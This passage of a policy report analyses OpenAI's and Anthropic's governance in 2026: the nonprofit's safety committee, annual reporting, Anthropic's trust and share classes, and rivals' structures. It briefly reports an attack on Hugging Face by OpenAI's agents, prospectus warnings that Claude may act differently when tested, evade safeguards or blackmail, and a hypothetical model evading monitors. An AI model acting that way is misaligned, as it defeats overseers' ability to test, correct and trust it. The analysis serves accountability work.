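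The secrecy of this contract is hard to justify. Disclosing which decisions need a committee's approval would not help anyone build a weapon, and would hardly help a rival build a better model. OpenAI could redact any confidential security details. California's attorney general was to receive the contract promptly and so can check its terms, but the people whose interests the committee protects cannot.

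### Whether the mission governs safety decisions

The promise to consider only the mission is the most important of the 20 commitments and the hardest to test. It concerns directors' reasons, which can differ even when their votes are the same. One director might approve a release to benefit the public and another to please investors.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on this point, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings staff missed beforehand. Those events are good evidence of weak safeguards but weaker evidence that directors put profit first, since the decisions may never have reached them. Minutes showing what the board knew and discussed would be far more useful for judging that.

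The promise also covers only what counts as safety or security. Directors must still balance the mission against stockholders' interests on everything else, and the group regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. A company could thus make careful decisions about a model while campaigning against a law that would require outside checks on those decisions.

Even directors who serve only the nonprofit face some financial pressure. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so halting an important release could reduce the money available for its charitable work. The warrant adds to this pressure because it pays out only if the shares become much more valuable within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed. The directors would not personally receive the money, and their legal duty is to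 the mission, but directors of a charity can easily persuade themselves that a larger endowment serves its mission.

The loss of the word "safely" from the mission on OpenAI's Form 990 did not release the directors from any duty, though it may indicate how OpenAI prefers to present itself. Critics often cite the change, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, treats it as the removal of safety from the nonprofit's mission. But the form only describes the mission. The binding text is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum left in place. On the day of the restructuring, the Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including "safe development and distribution".

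The *Report Card* makes a similar mistake about OpenAI's safety teams. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four of them since the restructuring, but its details spread the closures over roughly two years. The list includes the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed in 2024, well before it signed the memorandum. Repeated closures are still a reason for concern, but they can't all be evidence of a change since October 2025.

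### Two boards with nearly the same members

The nonprofit can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, which would be a powerful check if different people sat on the two boards. But for most of the first year, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so to discipline the company's directors they would have had to act against themselves or their colleagues.

Stockholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission. The Foundation's stake makes such a vote harder to win, and the Foundation alone would choose the replacements.

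In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. OpenAI features both of their companies as customers on its website. The memorandum requires most directors on the PBC's board to be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is its only member from management, so OpenAI can meet a narrow definition of independence even if several directors have business ties to the company.

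Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, as its second director without a seat on the PBC's board. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests. He had also advised the US government's centre for AI standards.

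The *Report Card* says that OpenAI did the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, and suggests that the move was for public relations. Those nine can outvote Christiano and Kolter on any matter that goes to the full board. But Christiano was an odd choice if OpenAI wanted only to reassure the public. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

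His expertise could matter more than his vote, because the committee now has another member who can recognise a poor safety argument. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee currently mostly fails that standard, because outsiders can verify very little of what it does.

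### What the nonprofit can find out

On paper, the nonprofit has better access to OpenAI than any outside evaluator. It can ask for advanced research, models and employees' help, and its own board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. The SSC's chair also receives everything the company regularly gives its directors, along with any additional safety information they receive.

But the chair's right guarantees him only the information that reaches the PBC's board, so if managers don't tell the board about a problem, they don't have to tell him either. Before the attack on Hugging Face, even the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the company's agents were doing. A committee that waited for reports from senior leaders would not have found out in time. It could have asked the staff directly, but it would have needed to know what to ask.

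Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, which is a suitable task but comes after the damage. Its power to halt releases would not have helped much, because the attack came from models that were still being tested. To prevent a similar incident, the committee would have to use its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models.

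That is a lot of work for part-time directors, and in September 2026 the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and had not appointed a chief executive. It had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on society's resilience to AI.

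The *Report Card* says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. The memorandum actually obliges the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the agreement that implements this term is not public. If the SSC lacks staff, the company may have refused a request, or the nonprofit may never have made one. If the nonprofit never asked, its board would be mainly responsible, since it can overrule the company on this point.

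At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit need not do such research itself but objects that Taylor left out its duty to oversee the company. He was answering a question about research, so his words don't prove that he had forgotten that duty, but they fit the pattern of the Foundation's hiring.

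The committee also depends on employees who are willing to speak. If Korbak and colleagues are right that their dismissal frightened the employees who remained, the committee's legal access to staff is less useful now than when OpenAI signed the memorandum.

### The annual report

OpenAI's most direct obligation to the public is to issue "fully public reports at least annually" showing its progress toward its mission. The first year ended on 28 October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December.

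The memorandum gives no calendar date, but "at least annually" most naturally means that no more than a year should pass without a report. On that reading, the first report is more than a month late. OpenAI might argue that a report on its first year can come out some time after the year has ended, as company accounts do. It could settle the matter by announcing a publication date.

A report issued on time might still have disclosed little. The memorandum does not specify how the PBC must measure progress, nor does it require the PBC to use an outside auditor or report failures. OpenAI could fill the report with the Foundation's grants and examples of people using ChatGPT for good purposes. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, but those grants do not show whether it controlled the company.

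Not For Private Gain proposed eight subjects for the report. A reader trying to judge the nonprofit's control would benefit most from the following:

- the contract language that defines the SSC's approval right;
- each occasion on which the SSC required safeguards or delayed a release;
- the number of staff and the amount of money available for oversight;
- when the SSC learned of each serious incident, and what it did next;
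- how directors on both boards handled conflicts between their duties.

The group also wants OpenAI to say whether it still stands by its promise in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The memorandum makes the Charter the source of the principles the PBC will follow, but this promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be more firmly binding. OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would decide that the promise applied. Since several companies now have similar capabilities, it should at least be able to say who would make that decision.

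The report would matter even more before OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. A listing would bring detailed disclosures for investors. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board and the SSC's contractual rights would both continue after the listing.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. The trial revealed more about the nonprofit's control than anything OpenAI had volunteered, and the sworn testimony is useful evidence whoever wins.

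The two formal delays are the clearest example. OpenAI had advertised the SSC's power to delay releases, and news that the committee had used it twice would have supported the company's claims about its structure. Yet the public learned of the delays only because a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath. Embarrassment can't easily explain OpenAI's silence. The company may have feared questions about the models concerned, or it may have kept quiet out of habit.

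The lawsuit also gave the public a fuller account of Altman's dismissal. In a deposition made public in late 2025, Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, described a 52-page memo he had written for other directors. In it he accused Altman of a pattern of lying to colleagues. Sutskever acknowledged that much of his material came from another executive, so the memo is evidence of what the directors had heard but does not prove it was true. It is still far more specific than the board's public explanation in 2023, which was little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

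Documents from the case also revealed directors' outside interests, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In all, he held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner.

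The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes show conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not prove that a director used his position to favour his own company. Outsiders would need to know whether the directors took part in the decisions and whether the terms were fair to judge that. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell which rules should have applied. After the disclosures, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise Altman's dealings, and the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation.

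A lawsuit is an unreliable substitute for regular disclosure. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence to help a rival's case and had no reason to ask about every matter of public interest. Kolter's answer left out the dates of the delays and the models involved, and the public could not ask follow-up questions.

### The attorneys general as the public's representatives

When the restructuring took effect, California's Attorney General said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Just over a year later, he sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, he attributed the attack on Hugging Face to an internal culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety".

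OpenAI defends its handling of the matter, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The memorandum promised Bonta's office quarterly meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet he still resorted to a subpoena. Whoever is right about the company's culture, the memorandum did not give him enough information to avoid a formal investigation.

Bonta's suit relies on other laws, so it does not directly test how a court would enforce the memorandum. He could bring a dispute about the memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court, where he filed the present case. The requirement for an annual report, which is missing, would be easy to enforce because a judge would not need to examine anyone's motives or understand how a model works.

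Nothing about the timing or content of the regular meetings is public. The attorneys general have good reason to keep some of what they hear confidential, especially during an investigation. But they could say whether the meetings have taken place, whether OpenAI has handed over the contract that defines the SSC's approval right, and when they expect the annual report.

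## Testing the trust at Anthropic and comparing companies that have none

Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no official has a comparable duty to protect its mission. Its founders relied instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a share of its directors.

### How the trust is meant to work

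Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. It is meant to have five trustees who between them know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, is a member. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was an early trustee and left in April 2024.

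The trust holds Class T stock, which entitles it to almost none of the company's money but lets it elect directors. Its share of the board grew in stages. In late 2023 it chose one of five directors, and a spokesperson told TheWrap that it would eventually choose three (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The last stage was due by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust now names four of seven directors, according to Reuters Breakingviews' *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026).

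The spokesperson confirmed that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. They can only choose and replace directors, who have the same balancing duty as directors of any PBC. Anthropic's general counsel told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

### What outsiders could check before 2026

Anthropic described the trust on its website in 2023 but did not publish the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers and who can change them. It said only in general terms that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement.

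The voting rules became known in 2024, when a researcher obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. To amend the certificate's provisions on the trust, Anthropic needed the consent of at least 75% of its directors and a special majority of stockholders. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree to any amendment that weakened the trust.

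That was partly reassuring, but the unpublished agreement could still contain an easier route. Anthropic had disclosed that the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the agreement, so the trustees might have to restrain the same parties that could sue them. This may be an ordinary feature of Delaware law that matters only if trustees break the rules, but outsiders could not tell without seeing the text.

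Outsiders could at least see that the trust was slow to use its powers. Months after two trustees left, it had not replaced them, and it had also left a board seat empty.

Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that found a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The paper still concluded that Anthropic's model was better than OpenAI's. Both conclusions came before outsiders could read the terms on which Anthropic would sell shares to the public. On 6 September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* noted that the founders' voting rights were still not in any public document.

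### What the prospectus brought into the open

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. A company must publish the statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November. The main part of such a filing is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and who controls it.

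Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The filing contains commercial facts that AI companies usually keep to themselves. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%, as Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported. A company has less freedom to call such facts proprietary when it wants to sell shares to the public than when it answers the Stanford transparency index. But the filing does not give the computing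 power used for any particular model.

The prospectus also sets out five classes of shares. thezvi and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explain them as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
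| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of directors who form a majority of the board |
| N | Amazon, Google and a charitable fund | Almost nothing; the shares become Class A when sold |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Certain special matters |

### Working a vote through the classes

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish every delay its board has ordered to a model's release. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their Class F share, with one vote each. If four oppose the proposal, the whole share counts against it, and it fails by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share backs it. Four people can therefore outvote all the other shareholders, although the founders together own only about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

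The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' share determines who fills the other three. thezvi notes that one of the trust's four seats has more complicated rules. If the trust can't fill that seat freely, it fully controls only three seats, which is not a majority.

If the board voted on whether to hold back a model that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release, four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and block the release. The trustees could not order them to do so, but they could replace directors who they thought had neglected the mission.

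thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. How much power the trust has in a serious dispute depends on the majorities required. If nearly all the employees had to agree, an override would be rare and would be a public sign that something was wrong. If a modest majority were enough, the trustees could do little more than delay a determined management. Those percentages are therefore the first thing to check in the certificate when assessing the trust.

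In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal say in a comparable dispute. Tying their votes to shares pledged to charity is a sensible precaution, since employees won't personally profit from those shares. But people who care about a charity also want their gift to be worth more, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same difficulty.

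The rules change again when most of the founders have left. The Class F share and the employees' Class E shares then end. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board also splits into three groups that serve three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of it in any year. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks this will probably happen long after the most dangerous decisions about AI have been made.

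Even then, the trust might not be the right body to make such decisions. thezvi thinks its members look chosen for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. A similar doubt applies to the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be excellent at questioning managers, but OpenAI's equivalent committee has Christiano and Zico Kolter, who can judge a technical safety argument for themselves.

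Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trust is supposed to keep management in check, but its majority legally allows a manager to help nominate directors.

The public cannot learn from any of these arrangements whether the trust has ever changed a decision. Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because it feared people would use it for cyberattacks. Reuters Breakingviews credits the company with that decision, and Anthropic does not appear to have said what part, if any, the trustees or their directors played. At OpenAI, the public at least knows that the committee has formally requested a delay twice.

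### What the prospectus says about dangerous models

Anthropic discloses a long list of risks. It warns that Claude may behave differently when it detects or infers that someone is testing it, may try to get around safeguards, and may act faster than human reviewers can judge its actions, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). The risks range from sophisticated cyberattacks to blackmail by models that nobody controls. Anthropic also tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the "short, medium or long-term".

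These admissions are important because a model that behaves well only when tested would undermine much of the evidence in Anthropic's system cards. But Anthropic already discusses the problem in those cards and in its risk reports, usually with figures. The prospectus adds a statement to investors, for which the company is legally accountable, that its tests may be misleading.

thezvi found that Anthropic's filing mentions the possibility of human extinction only briefly and treats aligning models mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, though KSL notes that the company has previously warned its technology could kill up to eight billion people. The filing also does not appear to break out what Anthropic spends on safety. That figure would help readers judge how far the company backs its warnings with money, and a company-wide total would reveal very little to rivals.

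thezvi also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors. An investor would take this as a business plan. A member of the public might take it as a description of the danger.

### Why a warning to investors is not a warning to the public

A prospectus covers what a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy. That often overlaps with what the public needs to know, because a disaster would also cost the company money.

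But suppose Anthropic discovered that an unreleased model had evaded its monitors for a month, and fixed the fault before any customer noticed. The company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the episode would not affect the share price. Other developers and the government would still want to hear about it, because their own models might have the same fault.

The gap between investors' interests and everyone else's is widest for the worst outcomes. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi remarks that both would perform identically if the company killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, though everyone else has to consider it.

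Companies also write these warnings partly to protect themselves, since an investor who loses money will find it harder to sue over a risk that the company described in advance. This gives a company reason to list everything that might go wrong and little reason to say how likely any of it is. The system card is a better source on how often Claude breaks out of its limits. A prospectus is much more useful on ownership, contracts and spending, because auditors check many of the figures and investors can sue over false ones.

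The Korea Times also proposes using securities law to improve safety disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes managers assess the internal controls behind their company's accounts, and at many companies an independent auditor must check the assessment. The proposal would extend these requirements to critical controls on AI. This could work for questions with a definite answer, such as whether monitoring covered every agent working inside the company. An auditor could not give the same assurance that a model will behave well when nobody is testing it. Companies would also need to publish the full reports, because otherwise the information available to the people who bear most of the risk would depend on what investors found interesting.

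### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, have filed public accounts for years, and neither has a special structure to protect a mission. They are a useful comparison for testing whether a trust or a stock market listing makes a developer more open.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls shareholders' votes | Who outside the company can enforce a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
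| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | The seven founders; the trust elects most directors | Large stockholders only |
| OpenAI | PBC, unlisted | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's founders | Nobody; the law requires no such purpose |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody |
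| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk | Nobody, since xAI gave up its benefit status |

Alphabet has three classes of shares, with one vote, ten votes and no vote per share, which keeps control with its founders. Its reports cover the whole group, so readers can learn little about DeepMind from them. The reports did not stop the company from publishing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and investors had no obvious financial reason to mind the delay.

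Shareholders can achieve little when one person controls the votes, as at Meta. For years the company resisted investors who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The investors had identified a risk to the public and to their own money but could not make the company act. Anthropic's founders will have the same power to refuse, but only if they agree among themselves.

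NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* doubts that this need to agree will matter much. Former employees told its columnist that colleagues found it hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. Those sources are anonymous, but the seven billionaires have worked together for years and each holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so their interests are closely aligned. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

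xAI once had a legal duty to the public that was in one respect stronger than Anthropic's. It was a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the registered purpose of advancing scientific discovery and understanding of the universe. Nevada's attorney general can sue such a company for drifting from its mission, whereas Delaware's has no such power over a PBC, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) pointed out in July 2025. A month later, CNBC reported that xAI had dropped the status while Musk was fighting OpenAI over its own public mission. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites the CNBC report in a later comparison of company structures.

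A company can therefore give up its public-benefit status without telling the public. Anyone who relies on that status should check the state's records at least once a year rather than trust the company's website or a year-old report.

Comparing the five companies doesn't show that legal structure determines openness. Anthropic scores best for disclosure and xAI scores at or near the bottom, which fits the idea that structure helps. But Google, an ordinary corporation, scored higher than nonprofit-controlled OpenAI in the Stanford index and tied with it on the Future of Life Institute's grade for sharing information. The founders' attitudes could explain both the structure a company chooses and how much it publishes.

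Fan and Nguyen compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. This would depend less on founders' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such a committee, so the rule would change most at companies like xAI. It would help outsiders more if the committee also had to report what it had stopped.

### Whether structure gives way to the market

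Maroussia Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. It compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with how each company behaved. If legal form mattered, the three should have acted differently from one another when their missions conflicted with making money. Lévesque finds that all three put money first.

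Lévesque's explanation is that frontier AI consumes too much capital. A developer has to keep raising money to train and run its models, so it can't disappoint investors for long. In *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of the study, she wrote that she expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit.

OpenAI abolished its profit caps to attract investors, which fits this account well. Anthropic's decision in February to give up its promise to pause training also fits, if competition counts as market pressure. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a legal analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, adds that stockholders, scarce staff paid in shares and big technology firms all exert pressure, because AI companies depend on them. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they supply its computing power, sell its models and compete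 with it, which may give them more influence than votes would.

Anthropic's accounts fit the explanation less well. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it, so it was not about to run out of money. Its commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, are a better reason to think it needs investors' approval.

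The best reply to Lévesque is that companies with public missions have sometimes acted against their financial interests. Anthropic delayed Mythos. It also refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude, and the government then designated it a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. According to AllMind, a federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The companies therefore haven't settled "all" of their conflicts in favour of money. But the founders could have made the same choices at an ordinary company they controlled, so these cases don't show that the trust made the difference.

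The prospectus suggests a different weakness from the one Lévesque stresses. Anthropic's structure protects it from outside investors, who can't outvote the founders, but not from competitive pressure. If the founders believe they must keep pace with OpenAI and Google, neither the Class F share nor a patient shareholder will slow them down, and the trust could do so only by risking an override. A rule that bound every developer would address that pressure directly.

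Lévesque also thinks a listing gives outsiders new opportunities through shareholder activism and securities law. The founders can defeat any proposal on a general matter, but activists can still use one to force the company to answer publicly, and investors can sue if they believe the company misled them. Anthropic owes the statement Delaware requires from a PBC only to its stockholders, but its shares closed their first day at $97.17, so any member of the public can now gain the right to read it for about that price.
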